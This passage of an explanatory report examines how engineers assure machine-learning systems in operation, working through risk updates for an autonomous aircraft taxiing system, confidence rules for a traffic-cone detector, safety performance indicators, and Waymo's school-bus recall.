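The computation these methods require also limits their use. Barez and colleagues report that training one kind of stand-in for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and developers may have to repeat the analysis after retraining. Some results may be reusable, since *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four small language models trained from different seeds developed strikingly similar large-scale structure. However, the models also differed in ways the researchers did not investigate, and a safety claim may depend on such differences.

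Some developers may want to use probes as alarms during operation. Barez and colleagues warn that probes can stop working without any visible error when the inputs change, and advise developers to track their performance on live data. Using a probe as an alarm adds an assumption to the safety case, and somebody has to monitor that assumption.

### When a failure does not show its cause

Opacity makes operational data both more necessary and harder to interpret. Suppose a cart running version B hits a worker who was crouching in grey overalls, in dim light, near the edge of the camera's view. Any of these four conditions, or several together, could have caused the cart's failure to detect the worker. Once investigators knew the MCAS rule, they could tell which other flights were at risk, but the cart's log gives no comparable way to tell which other people are in danger.

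Waiting for more incidents is slow. Each cart meets a crouching person about once in ten days and fails to detect one in ten of them, so it misses someone about every 100 days. Nine times in ten the person hears the beeper and jumps clear, so each cart has a collision of this kind about once in 1,000 days. The other misses may go unrecorded, because the cart does not record a person it failed to detect. A fleet of 100 carts would have a collision about every ten days, which is enough to reveal a pattern, but more people would be injured.

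The engineers can learn faster by staging the scenes they photograph. Four conditions that are each present or absent give 16 combinations, and 100 pictures of each would expose a miss rate of one in ten. But this works only for conditions the engineers have thought of. Barez and colleagues point out that networks may represent the world in ways people have no words for, so the real cause may not be one of those conditions.

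Adding pictures of crouching people to the training data may well fix the fault the engineers found. It also produces a new version of the model, so they have to repeat the earlier tests. Until they know how far the original fault extends, the warehouse manager must either slow every cart in every aisle or accept a risk that nobody has measured.

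## An aircraft taxiing system: turning an assumption into a number to watch

If engineers can't predict from a neural network's parameters when it will fail, they can put safeguards around it and count how often those safeguards have to act and how often they work. Denney and Pai apply this idea to an aircraft that taxis without a pilot. They argue that existing methods could show which part of a safety argument had failed, but not how much more dangerous the system had become. Their method uses counts from operation to update the estimate of accident risk. The numbers in their example are illustrative and don't come from a real aircraft.

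Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, used a flight simulator to test the steering system, which comes from an actual aviation project. A camera on the wing sends images to a network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. The network estimates how far the nose wheel is from the runway centreline and how far the aircraft has turned away from the runway's direction. A conventional controller steers using these estimates, and the aircraft should stay within two metres of the centreline. The system must avoid a lateral runway overrun, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) concerns a related system at level A, the most demanding design assurance level for aircraft software.

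### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram shows how an accident could happen and what should prevent it. The event in which people lose control of a hazard is in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Safeguards, called barriers, sit on the paths between them.

Denney and Pai draw a diagram for taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility and without crosswind. The event in the middle is the aircraft straying too far from the centreline. The diagram shows two possible causes, a malfunctioning controller and runway markings that the camera cannot see. Four barriers should stop these from causing the event: runtime monitoring, a controller failover, redundancy, and a "perception failover" that disengages the neural network. If the aircraft strays anyway, emergency braking should stop it before it leaves the runway.

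Each barrier has an integrity, the probability that it does its job in the stated conditions. Denney, Pai and Whiteside distinguish integrity from reliability in *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*. Reliability also counts faults that do not affect safety, so a failover that sometimes disengages a healthy network is unreliable but may still have high integrity.

Engineers calculate the risk from left to right. They multiply the probability of each cause by the probability that every barrier on its path fails, then combine the paths without double-counting cases where both causes occur. Denney, Pai and Whiteside used diagrams of this kind in a safety case for NASA flights of small drones beyond their pilots' sight, which the FAA approved.

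### From a target to an indicator

The target level of safety is the highest acceptable probability of an accident per unit of operation. In the taxiing example, it is one overrun per million taxi operations. To turn this target into an indicator, engineers need an event to count (overruns), a threshold (one) and an exposure, which is the amount of operation they count over (a million taxi operations).

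An indicator can also cover particular conditions. If 10% of taxi operations take place on wet runways at dusk, Denney and Pai would allow one overrun in 100,000 of those. That works out to one overrun per million operations overall, which is the whole target, leaving no allowance for overruns in other conditions. A real safety case would need a stricter limit for wet runways at dusk.

Counting overruns is also far too slow to give warning, so Denney and Pai set indicators for the causes and barriers as well. For the perception failover, the indicator is no more than two failures in ten taxi operations. They want every quantity in the safety argument to have an indicator, and the argument to explain why each indicator matters. Their software, AdvoCATE, imports data from simulations or sensors and shows each indicator in green or red. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground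 Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) proposes connecting an assurance case to the software that operators already use to monitor a vehicle.

### Updating one barrier

Suppose engineers test the perception failover 32 times before release and it fails 8 times. The simplest estimate of its integrity is 24/32, or 0.75, but with so few tests the true value could be quite different. Denney and Pai therefore describe the unknown integrity, p, with a beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 that is higher at more plausible values. Here the curve is Beta(24, 8), whose height is proportional to p²³ × (1 − p)⁷. Its mean is 0.75 and its standard deviation is about 0.075.

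After release, the operator wants to get more aircraft through the runway, so it lets the aircraft deviate further before the failover disengages the network. In the next ten taxi operations, the failover fails to meet its original requirement four times. For a given p, the probability of six successes and four failures is proportional to p⁶ × (1 − p)⁴. Under Bayes' theorem, engineers multiply this by the earlier curve to get p²⁹ × (1 − p)¹¹, or Beta(30, 12). In effect, they add the new successes and failures to the old ones. The mean falls to 30/42, or 0.714.

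The engineers keep counting against the original requirement even though the operator has loosened it. If they switched to the looser rule, a late disengagement would count as a success and the record would no longer show the effect of the change. This may overstate the danger, because an aircraft that disengages the network a little late can still stay on the runway.

### From the barrier to the accident

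The engineers had also assumed, from earlier data, that the markings are obscured in 5% of operations. Denney and Pai represent this as Beta(10, 190), which is equivalent to having seen obscured markings in 10 of 200 operations. They reason that the markings must have been obscured in each of the four operations in which the failover failed. Adding these four occurrences in ten operations gives Beta(14, 196), with a mean of 6.7%.

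Putting both new values into the risk model raises the estimated probability of an overrun from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000. If everything else in the model stays the same, these two results imply a simple formula:

overrun probability ≈ 0.000001 + 0.0012 × (probability of obscured markings) × (1 − failover integrity)

The first term covers overruns that begin with a controller malfunction. The factor of 0.0012 is the probability that every other barrier on the obscured-markings path also fails. With the original values, 0.0012 × 0.05 × 0.25 is 1.5 in 100,000. Adding the first term brings the total to 1.6 in 100,000.

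Dividing the new estimate by the old one gives a risk ratio of 1.49, so the estimated risk has risen by about half. Both estimates fall into the broad "low" category of the aviation risk matrix, and Denney and Pai suggest that the change to the failover may be acceptably safe. However, the original estimate of 1.60 in 100,000 was already above the example's own limit of one in 100,000. This doesn't matter in an illustration, but in a real case the engineers would have to resolve it first, because a small increase doesn't make a change acceptable if the baseline risk was already too high.

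Most of the increase behind the ratio of 1.49 comes from the obscured markings, although Denney and Pai attribute the ratio to the change in the failover. The formula gives a ratio of 1.13 with the lower integrity alone and 1.31 with the higher rate of obscured markings alone. The operator can restore the failover's old setting, but fixing the markings may require repainting the runway.

### Loosening a second barrier

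Next, the operator lets the aircraft stray further from the centreline, so emergency braking starts later. Denney and Pai suppose that the braking now has an integrity of about 0.96. The overrun estimate rises to about 2.4 in 10,000, the risk category goes from low to medium, and the system no longer meets its target. They give a risk ratio of about 10, measured against the risk after the first change. The risk is about 15 times the original baseline.

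The tenfold jump implies that the braking system's failure rate has risen from about 0.4% to 4%. The change may not sound large when expressed as a fall in the success rate from about 99.6% to 96%.

Even at this higher risk, the next 1,000 taxi operations in these conditions have a nearly 80% chance of passing without an overrun. The operator would see shorter waits for the runway and no accidents, and might reasonably conclude that both changes had worked. Practical drift goes unnoticed in this way. Vistair's *the effect of practical drift on safety management in aviation* credits the theory to Scott Snook. The safety consultant Bob Baron gives the example of an airline whose staff had stopped using its safe procedures for shift handovers. After an accident, the airline immediately tried to return to them.

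Denney and Pai stress that people who loosen a barrier are usually not trying to undermine safety. They compare it to keeping up with traffic when everyone is speeding. Designers of taxiing systems also have a good reason to avoid needless caution, since an aircraft that keeps stopping blocks the runway. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing demonstration in which monitors could slow or halt the aircraft, and lists minimizing unnecessary stops as a requirement.

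Denney and Pai suggest detecting drift by regularly recalculating the risk ratio and fitting a line to the results. A rising line would be a warning to the operator even if each change looked acceptable on its own.

### Ten uses or four?

The two updates in the example are inconsistent. For the failover's integrity, Denney and Pai count ten uses of the failover, six of them successful, but they count only four operations in which the markings were obscured. On this path of the diagram, the failover has to act only when the markings are obscured. Either it acted four times and failed every time, or the markings were obscured in all ten operations.

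The formula shows how much this matters:

| Counts from the ten operations | Probability of obscured markings | Failover integrity | Overruns per 100,000 | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original baseline) | 0.050 | 0.750 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 4 obscured, 10 uses (Denney and Pai) | 0.067 | 0.714 | 2.39 | 1.49 |
| 4 obscured, 4 uses | 0.067 | 0.667 | 2.77 | 1.73 |
| 10 obscured, 10 uses | 0.095 | 0.714 | 3.37 | 2.10 |

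Either consistent count gives a higher risk than the published risk. The failover may also have activated for reasons missing from the diagram, such as shadows on the runway. The counts of ten uses and four obscured markings could then both be right, but the engineers would need to add the missing causes and their risks to the model.

The discrepancy arises because Denney and Pai calculate successes by subtracting the number of failures from the number of taxi operations, so an operation in which the failover never had to act counts as a success. Over a longer period this can hide a serious fault. Suppose the markings are obscured in 50 of 1,000 operations, and the failover fails in 25 of those 50. Its true integrity is 0.5, but the engineers would record 975 successes and 25 failures, and after adding the original tests they would estimate an integrity of 0.97. Even if they counted the obscured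 markings correctly, they would put the risk at about 0.3 overruns in 100,000, less than a fifth of the baseline, when it would really be about 3.1, nearly double the baseline.

In 2023, Denney and colleagues presented a simpler rule that leaves an estimate unchanged unless failures exceed the expected number. That would stop the estimated risk from falling in this case, but it would not reveal that the failover had become worse. The engineers need to record every time the failover should have acted, whether or not it did. They also need to identify those occasions without relying on the neural network, for example by having someone review a sample of the camera images.

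### What ten operations can show

Ten operations are too few to judge the failover. If it were unchanged and still failed a quarter of the times it had to act, it would exceed the limit of two failures in about 47% of sets of ten uses, turning the indicator red. It would fail four or more times in about 22% of sets, so the four failures in the example are weak evidence that the operator's change made the barrier worse.

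The indicator can also miss a decline. If the failure rate rose to 40%, the failover would still stay within the limit about one time in six. With 100 uses and a limit of 32 failures, the indicator would wrongly flag the failover about 5% of the time if its failure rate had not changed, and would miss a rise to 40% about 6% of the time. The failover acts only when something goes wrong, so a single aircraft could take years to reach 100 uses, and operators would probably have to combine data from a fleet.

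The same ten operations are much stronger evidence about the markings. If the markings are obscured 5% of the time, the chance of four or more cases in ten operations is about one in 1,000. Yet the update raises the estimate only from 5% to 6.7%, because the engineers gave their earlier data the weight of 200 operations. Such a small change may be sensible if the new cases are bad luck, but not if the paint on one runway has worn away, because the earlier data came from markings in better condition. Engineers should therefore check whether new data are plausible under the old assumption before averaging the two, and in this case someone should inspect the runway.

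The one-in-1,000 figure depends on the operations being independent. Ten aircraft that use the same runway on the same foggy evening all encounter the same markings, so the ten observations provide little more evidence than one.

### Whether the old tests still apply

Denney and Pai say that their calculation is reasonable only if the safety case shows that the tests represent real operation. The simulations by Asaadi and colleagues, for example, covered clear and overcast weather between 7:30 in the morning and 2 in the afternoon, so they would be weak evidence of how the system performs on a wet runway at dusk.

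Engineers disagree about whether to use this kind of statistics for software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to predicting software failures with methods designed for random hardware failures. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples do not meet the method's conditions. According to *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, one condition is that the probability of success stays the same from trial to trial. The chapter also reports that engineers have successfully used the approach to assess software that protects British nuclear plants.

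Ladkin's reply is a persuasive defence of the method in general. Software can respond identically to identical inputs and still fail at a steady rate if the mix of inputs is steady. But the taxiing example does not meet the condition, because the operator changed the failover between the tests and the ten operations. The 32 tests were done on an earlier version of the barrier. Without those tests, the engineers would estimate the new integrity at 6/10, and the risk ratio would rise from 1.49 to about 2.1. That estimate would rest on only ten operations, so it would be better to test the new setting before using it.

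### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities of several barriers also assumes that they fail independently. Rushby explains in *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence* that this is often untrue of software, even when engineers deliberately make the backup different from the original, because some situations are difficult for both. The probability that two barriers fail together is the product of their failure rates plus their covariance, which measures how far the same situations are difficult for both.

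Suppose two barriers each fail one time in ten. If they are independent, both fail together one time in 100. But suppose each fails half the time on the darkest tenth of evenings and less often on the others, so that its overall failure rate is still one in ten. Both would then fail together nearly three times in 100, although each barrier's overall failure rate would be unchanged.

Denney and Pai reduce this problem by estimating each barrier's integrity for one set of conditions, but conditions still vary within a set, as some wet evenings are darker than others. The problem would be worse if the emergency braking also relied on a camera. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* examines such a system, which uses a neural network for vision. To find shared weaknesses, operators have to record which barriers failed in the same operation, because separate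 failure totals for each barrier don't include that information.

### The uncertainty behind the estimate

Although Denney and Pai describe each quantity with a full distribution, their software passes only the means through the risk model. If the quantities are independent, this gives the right average risk but doesn't show how uncertain it is. After the ten operations, the failover's integrity could plausibly be from 0.57 to 0.84. Putting this range and the one for the markings through the formula gives a risk of roughly 1.1 to 4.3 overruns in 100,000, or 0.7 to 2.7 times the baseline. The ratio of 1.49 is therefore compatible with no increase in risk, even before allowing for uncertainty about the other barriers. Denney and Pai plan to include these ranges in later versions.

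Their method for setting the initial distribution also fails for very good barriers. If a barrier passed all 32 tests, the formulas would give it an integrity of exactly 1 with no uncertainty. A braking system that works 99.6% of the time has an 88% chance of passing 32 tests in a row, so it would usually get this result. Engineers would have to start from a more cautious distribution, and Denney and Pai mention conservative Bayesian inference as one option they have not yet explored.

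They acknowledge that people may doubt such precise probabilities for rare accidents, and offer the risk ratio as a partial answer. The ratio does help. If the other barriers on the obscured-markings path failed ten times as often as assumed, both overrun estimates would be nearly ten times too low, but the ratio would only change from 1.49 to 1.52. Denney and colleagues described the purpose of the risk model in 2023 as "insight, not numbers", and the ratio may be enough for noticing that an aircraft has become less safe. But whether the aircraft may keep taxiing depends on the absolute risk, and engineers need good evidence about every barrier in the diagram to estimate that.

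## A traffic-cone detector: how far confidence should fall after a violation

Denney and Pai wanted an indicator for every quantity in the taxiing argument. The safety case for a self-driving car is usually too large for that, so its makers have to choose which claims to monitor. They also have to decide how much a bad reading should lower their confidence. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich proposed a rule for this and tried it on software that detects traffic cones. Their rule lowers confidence much more than Bayes' theorem would.

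### What counts as an indicator

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires makers to use safety performance indicators (SPIs). Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, explain that an SPI must use measured rather than theoretical values, and must have both a threshold and a connected claim. A camera's 1% miss rate is not yet an SPI, because whether 1% is acceptable depends on the car's other sensors and on where the car drives. Smooth cornering may matter to passengers, but it is an ordinary performance measure unless a claim in the safety case depends on it.

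When a measurement crosses the threshold, UL 4600 treats the connected claim as false. But a claim can also be false while its SPI stays within the threshold, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. For example, a detector could stay within its limit for missed cones and still miss every cone that has fallen over.

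A single incident may not cross the threshold. If the safety case allows one incident of a given kind per 100 million kilometres, Koopman and Kane would look at the whole fleet's record before deciding that the claim had failed. UL 4600 does not let makers rely on such lagging indicators alone. It also recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with the harm that later occurred, and recalibrating the indicators if they predicted badly.

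### Starting from counter-evidence

Engineers can choose indicators using Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's procedure, in which they ask what evidence from operation would contradict each claim. In the self-driving example, engineers investigate when the fleet's rate of missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles is more than 10% above the rate in tests. The detector comfortably beat its safety requirement in those tests, so it would still meet the requirement after a 10% rise. Engineers also investigate when camera images are unlike any in the test data or when a camera has gone more than six months without calibration.

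Engineers then work out which claims the trigger affects. If they find a good rebuttal, for instance that other sensors detected the pedestrians the camera missed, they should record it in the argument. Otherwise they have to act, perhaps by limiting the cars' speed or keeping them out of certain areas.

A trigger set at a 10% rise needs a lot of data. If a fleet normally misses four pedestrians per 1,000 miles, chance alone would set off the trigger in more than a third of 1,000-mile periods. The engineers would need about 100,000 miles, or 400 expected misses, for a 10% rise to be twice the typical random variation.

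Another way to choose is to look for the claims experts are least sure of. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, asked experts how far they accepted each of five basic claims about a roadworks function and how much information they had. For three claims, the uncertainty exceeded the limit. The researchers tried to resolve these doubts with further arguments and evidence, and defined SPIs where only data from the road would help. They know of no widely used standard method for specifying SPIs.

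### Indicators that check the indicators

Engineers may choose badly whichever method they use, so Ratiu and colleagues propose eight "meta-SPIs". One detects accidents that happened without any violation of a lower-level indicator, which means the leading indicators gave no warning. Another detects new violations of an indicator while engineers are still analysing the previous ones, a sign that the safety team cannot keep up. Others detect violations that nobody can explain, or that continue after the maker has responded.

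Makers could calculate most of these from records they should already keep. The first tests the indicators most directly, but only after an accident, so a growing number of unexplained violations is a more useful warning.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) studied a driving function that has to recognize motorway roadworks, and ran its cone detector in a driving simulator. In earlier tests, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%.

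Herd and Heinemann express confidence in subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For *r* observations that support the claim and *s* that contradict it:

- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The three values add up to 1. The number 2 is a conventional setting for yes-or-no claims, and a larger number would make uncertainty shrink more slowly. For the cone tests, belief is 0.9558, disbelief 0.0434 and uncertainty 0.0008. Adding half the uncertainty to the belief gives a single probability, here 0.9562.

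This opinion contains the same information as a beta distribution, but it makes missing evidence easier to see. A detector that nobody has tested and one that has found 500 of 1,000 cones both get a probability of 0.5, but uncertainty is 1 for the untested detector and 0.002 for the tested one.

Herd and Heinemann thought 0.0008 was too low for their detector, because the test images might have had flaws they did not know about. They therefore added some uncertainty before starting the simulation.

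### The update rule

In each frame of the simulated drive, a monitor counts the cones within a set distance and how many of them the detector missed. If the detector missed at least half, the frame is a violation. After ten frames, the monitor uses the same formulas to turn the numbers of good frames and violations into an opinion. A window with eight good frames and two violations gives a belief of 0.67, a disbelief of 0.17 and an uncertainty of 0.17.

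The rule then updates the claim in two steps, starting with cumulative fusion. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (Jøsang, 2007) states that this is equivalent to ordinary Bayesian updating, so it amounts to adding the new counts to the old ones. The new counts are eight good frames and two violations, in which the detector missed at least half of the cones. They lower the probability only from 0.9562 to 0.9555.

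Herd and Heinemann wanted good frames to raise confidence gradually and any violation to lower it at once. They therefore added a second step, the "refuting challenger", which comes from Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*. It moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the window's disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. In its simplest form:

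new belief = belief after fusion × (1 − the window's disbelief)

The window's disbelief is 2/12, so belief in the claim falls by a sixth, to about 0.80. This drop of 16 percentage points is about 250 times the drop from fusion alone. If a window has no violations, its disbelief is zero, so the second step changes nothing.

In one simulated scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered, but ended the drive lower than it began. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night-time drive provided too few frames to remove all uncertainty.

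The rule therefore behaved as its designers intended. However, Herd and Heinemann did not compare the fall in belief with how dangerous the detector had become, so the scenarios do not show whether belief fell by the right amount.

### The size of the penalty

The drop to 0.80 has the same effect on belief as relabelling as missed about 390 of the cones the detector found in the tests. Starting from the original test counts, it would take nearly 9,000 good frames in a row to restore belief to its earlier level. Belief would recover faster in the simulation, because the added uncertainty gives new frames more weight.

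Moving the same amount to uncertainty instead of disbelief would also lower belief to 0.80, but about 45 good frames would then restore it. Herd and Heinemann chose disbelief because they regard a violation as specific evidence against the claim. Their choice is reasonable, but it makes recovery take about 200 times as long.

The length of the window also affects the updated belief, even when the detector is the same. If the same two violations fell within a five-frame window, belief would drop to 0.68. In a 100-frame window it would drop to 0.94, and in a 1,000-frame window it would rise to 0.97, because the good frames would outweigh the penalty.

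A more serious problem appears over long periods, because each good frame adds less to the belief as evidence accumulates, while each violation removes the same share. If one frame in 1,000 is a violation, belief under the formula above would fall to about 0.59 after 10,000 frames and 0.11 after 100,000, which is less than three hours of driving at ten frames a second. Adding the counts instead would give a probability of 0.998. Belief under this rule is therefore a poor estimate of how often the detector works, and a limit set for the first hour of driving would be wrong by the tenth.

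The disbelief value could still serve as an alarm. Herd and Heinemann suggest that operators could call for human oversight or retraining when disbelief passes a limit, and could wait for a minimum amount of evidence to avoid overreacting. They also value a record that connects each violation to a claim. But an operator could respond quickly by acting on the violations directly, and keep a separate Bayesian estimate of how well the detector works.

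### Cones and frames are different units

The tests count cones and the monitor counts frames, so adding the two counts together treats finding one cone as equivalent to getting through one frame without missing half its cones. The table shows how often a detector that performs exactly as it did in the tests would cause violations, assuming it misses each cone independently.

| Cones within range | Frames that are violations | Ten-frame windows with a violation |
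|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 36% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 59% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.15% | 1.5% |

With two cones in range, the detector would be penalized in more than half of all windows even if it had not become any worse. Engineers could correct this by calculating how many violations the claim predicts and penalizing only violations beyond that number. The trigger in Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's pedestrian example works this way, comparing the miss rate on the road with the miss rate in tests.

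The monitor also counts a frame with no cones as a good frame. Driving along an empty road for 10,000 frames would raise belief from 0.956 to 0.991, although the detector had no cones to find. The taxiing example had the same fault, because it counted an operation as a success even when the failover never had to act. The monitor should skip empty frames.

### One hidden cone, many violations

Herd and Heinemann assume that their windows are independent, and they plan to relax this assumption. The windows do not overlap, so each contains new frames. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) treats opinions as independent if they rest on separate bodies of information, and distinguishes this from statistical independence. Consecutive windows can provide separate bodies of information and still be statistically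 dependent, because they often show the same cones in the same light.

For example, a car travelling at 80 kilometres an hour takes about three seconds to reach a cone 65 metres ahead. At ten frames a second, that is 30 frames, or three windows. If this is the only cone in range and the detector misses it throughout, belief falls from 0.956 to below 0.005. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives 0.945, but it also counts one missed cone as 30 separate failures. Counting each cone once, as detected in time or not, would avoid this problem and bring the road data closer to the units of the test data.

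### Bayesian updating with less old data

Bayesian updating responded so weakly because Herd and Heinemann's calculation gives each of the 2,440 test cones the same weight as each new frame. If the tests are less relevant to the road, engineers can give them less weight. If they counted the tests as 20 observations with the same success rate, the window with two violations would lower the probability from 0.92 to 0.88. They would have to justify the number 20, but they could do so by comparing the test images with the road. It is harder to say what evidence would justify the size of the penalty.

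In later work, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) argue in *CUBICS* that a single failure rate is rarely adequate for a learned component, because its performance depends so much on context. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and make separate Bayesian updates for each one. When the situation is uncertain, the monitor divides each observation between the possible ones. They also combine the results into an overall figure, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

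Suppose earlier drives had included only 40 frames with partly hidden cones, of which 38 were good. Two violations in the next ten such frames would lower the probability for that situation from 0.93 to 0.90, without a special penalty. The makers could slow the car near partly hidden cones and leave its speed unchanged elsewhere. This works only if somebody has listed partly hidden cones as a situation. Dividing the data more finely leaves fewer observations in each group, so uncertainty stays high for longer.

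### Who counts the missed cones?

The simulator provides the position of every cone, so the monitor can count the ones the detector missed, but a car on the road doesn't have this information. Bloomfield and Rushby note that it is difficult to build safeguards for such systems that do not also rely on machine learning to perceive their surroundings. A second detector could check the first, but both may miss the same cone in heavy rain.

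Some indicators need less ground truth. One of Laxman and colleagues' SPIs measures how often the car first detects an object too late, when the time left before a collision is below a set minimum. If a cone first appears in the car's data at a distance of ten metres, the detector probably missed it in earlier frames. The car's own records are enough to identify these late detections, but the indicator doesn't include cones the car never detects.

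Makers can also monitor how often the car leaves the conditions for which they tested it. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, include this in a calculation for a stop-sign detector designed for German roads. They assume the worst, that the detector fails every time it is used elsewhere:

failure probability ≤ (failure rate within scope) × (1 − share of use out of scope) + (share of use out of scope)

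If the detector fails on 0.15% of signs within its scope and 0.05% of its use is outside it, the total is 0.2%, which just meets the target. If cars start crossing into France more often and the outside share doubles to 0.1%, the total rises to 0.25% and the claim no longer holds. Location data would reveal this change even if nobody knew which signs the detector had missed.

People probably have to look at recorded images to find the cones that a car never detected. If one frame in 1,000 contains a violation, they would need to check about 10,000 randomly chosen frames to find ten, and the results might arrive weeks after the drive. Herd and Heinemann's penalty would then no longer be immediate, and the car would have been driving past roadworks in the meantime.

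## Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Cones that a self-driving car failed to detect are hard to count, because the car's own sensors usually provide the only record. In Austin, Texas, school buses provide a second record of one kind of mistake, because they carry cameras that film vehicles passing them illegally. From autumn 2025, the footage repeatedly showed driverless taxis doing this. The taxis belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release, issued a fix and recalled 3,067 vehicles, but further violations followed. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began examining whether the fix had worked.

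Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, which include flashing red lights and a stop arm that swings out from the side, and they must stay stopped. A safety case for a robotaxi there needs a claim that the car does this. For Waymo, that claim depended on at least three assumptions:

- a change to one component would leave the car's behaviour around buses intact;
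- a fix for the cause that engineers had found would end the violations;
- the human backup would answer correctly when the software needed help.

### The August 2025 release

According to Waymo's account of the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The software release of 20 August 2025, which reached the fleet broadly in mid-September, changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

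The robotaxi had no reason to make way for the school bus. Philip Koopman, who helped to define safety performance indicators for UL 4600, points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a bus loading children will not move until it has closed its door and switched off its signals.

Tests of the separate components could easily miss this kind of fault. Suppose the old prediction method wrongly predicted that a stopped school bus would pull out once in 10,000 stops, and the new method does so once in 500. If the new method also makes fewer mistakes about cyclists and ordinary cars, its overall accuracy rises, because school buses are a tiny share of the test cases. The features for making way would also pass their own tests, since they respond to predictions as designed, so only a test of the whole car at a stopped bus would show the problem.

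In October, Waymo's engineers found that the new predictions had increased the rate at which its cars passed school buses with the stop arm out. That increase is the main evidence against the first assumption.

### Which parts of the safety case to redo

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to decide what a change like this puts in doubt. Under current practice, developers who retrain a learned component have to repeat all six stages of AMLAS. The proposal borrows from transfer learning, in which developers keep some layers of a neural network fixed and retrain the others. In transfer assurance, developers keep the parts of the safety case that the change does not affect and redo the rest.

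Before release, developers set up monitors for the assumptions in the original safety case, much as in Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's procedure. If they trained a speech recognizer on adult voices, for instance, they need a monitor that detects other voices. When a monitor triggers, or when somebody wants to improve the model, people who understand the safety case assess which parts of it are affected. They may decide that restricting where or when the system operates is enough. If they retrain the model, they choose a method that limits how much they have to assure again. They then repeat the affected stages of AMLAS and update the monitors.

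For Waymo's August release, the division might have looked like this:

| Part of the safety case | After the change to prediction |
|---|---|
| Requirement to stay stopped for a school bus | Keep |
| Evidence that the car detects buses, lights and stop arms | Keep, if the release left detection unchanged |
| Evidence about the prediction method | Redo |
| Evidence about features that use the predictions, such as making way for buses | Redo, although nobody edited these features |
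| Tests of the whole car at stopped buses | Redo |
| Monitors and thresholds in service | Review, and watch the new version closely at first |

The features that use the predictions are the easiest to overlook. Kelly and McDermid's method of tracing every claim that depends on a changed item would find them only if someone had recorded in the argument that staying behind a bus depended on predicting what the bus would do.

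Waymo did not say in the recall report whether the new prediction method was learned. If it was, nobody could list the affected behaviours by reading the model, and deciding what to keep would be a guess. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partly assuring models that developers train incrementally. A company that can replay recorded scenes in simulation should probably rerun all its whole-car tests after every release, because wrongly skipping a test is much worse than running an unnecessary one.

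### How the fault came to light

In the first known event, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then carried on before the stop arm had retracted. Nobody issued a citation, and Waymo found the event through its own field monitoring.

On the same date in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus, paused, and drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a local television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a bus. This may or may not be the same event, since the descriptions differ slightly. On 17 October NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives media reports as the reason. The agency thought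 it very likely that similar incidents had happened before, given how far the fleet drives.

Koopman accuses Waymo of acting only once the public was watching. The recall report can't confirm or refute this because it dates the engineers' analysis only to October, and they may have begun it before or after NHTSA stepped in. Waymo's monitoring worked to the extent that it recorded the September event and later showed a rising rate.

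Austin's school bus cameras provided evidence that Waymo's monitoring could not, because they record possible violations whether or not the car recognized the bus. The school district put them on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the system automatically sends footage of possible violations to a contractor, whose staff filter it, and the school district's police decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's owner.

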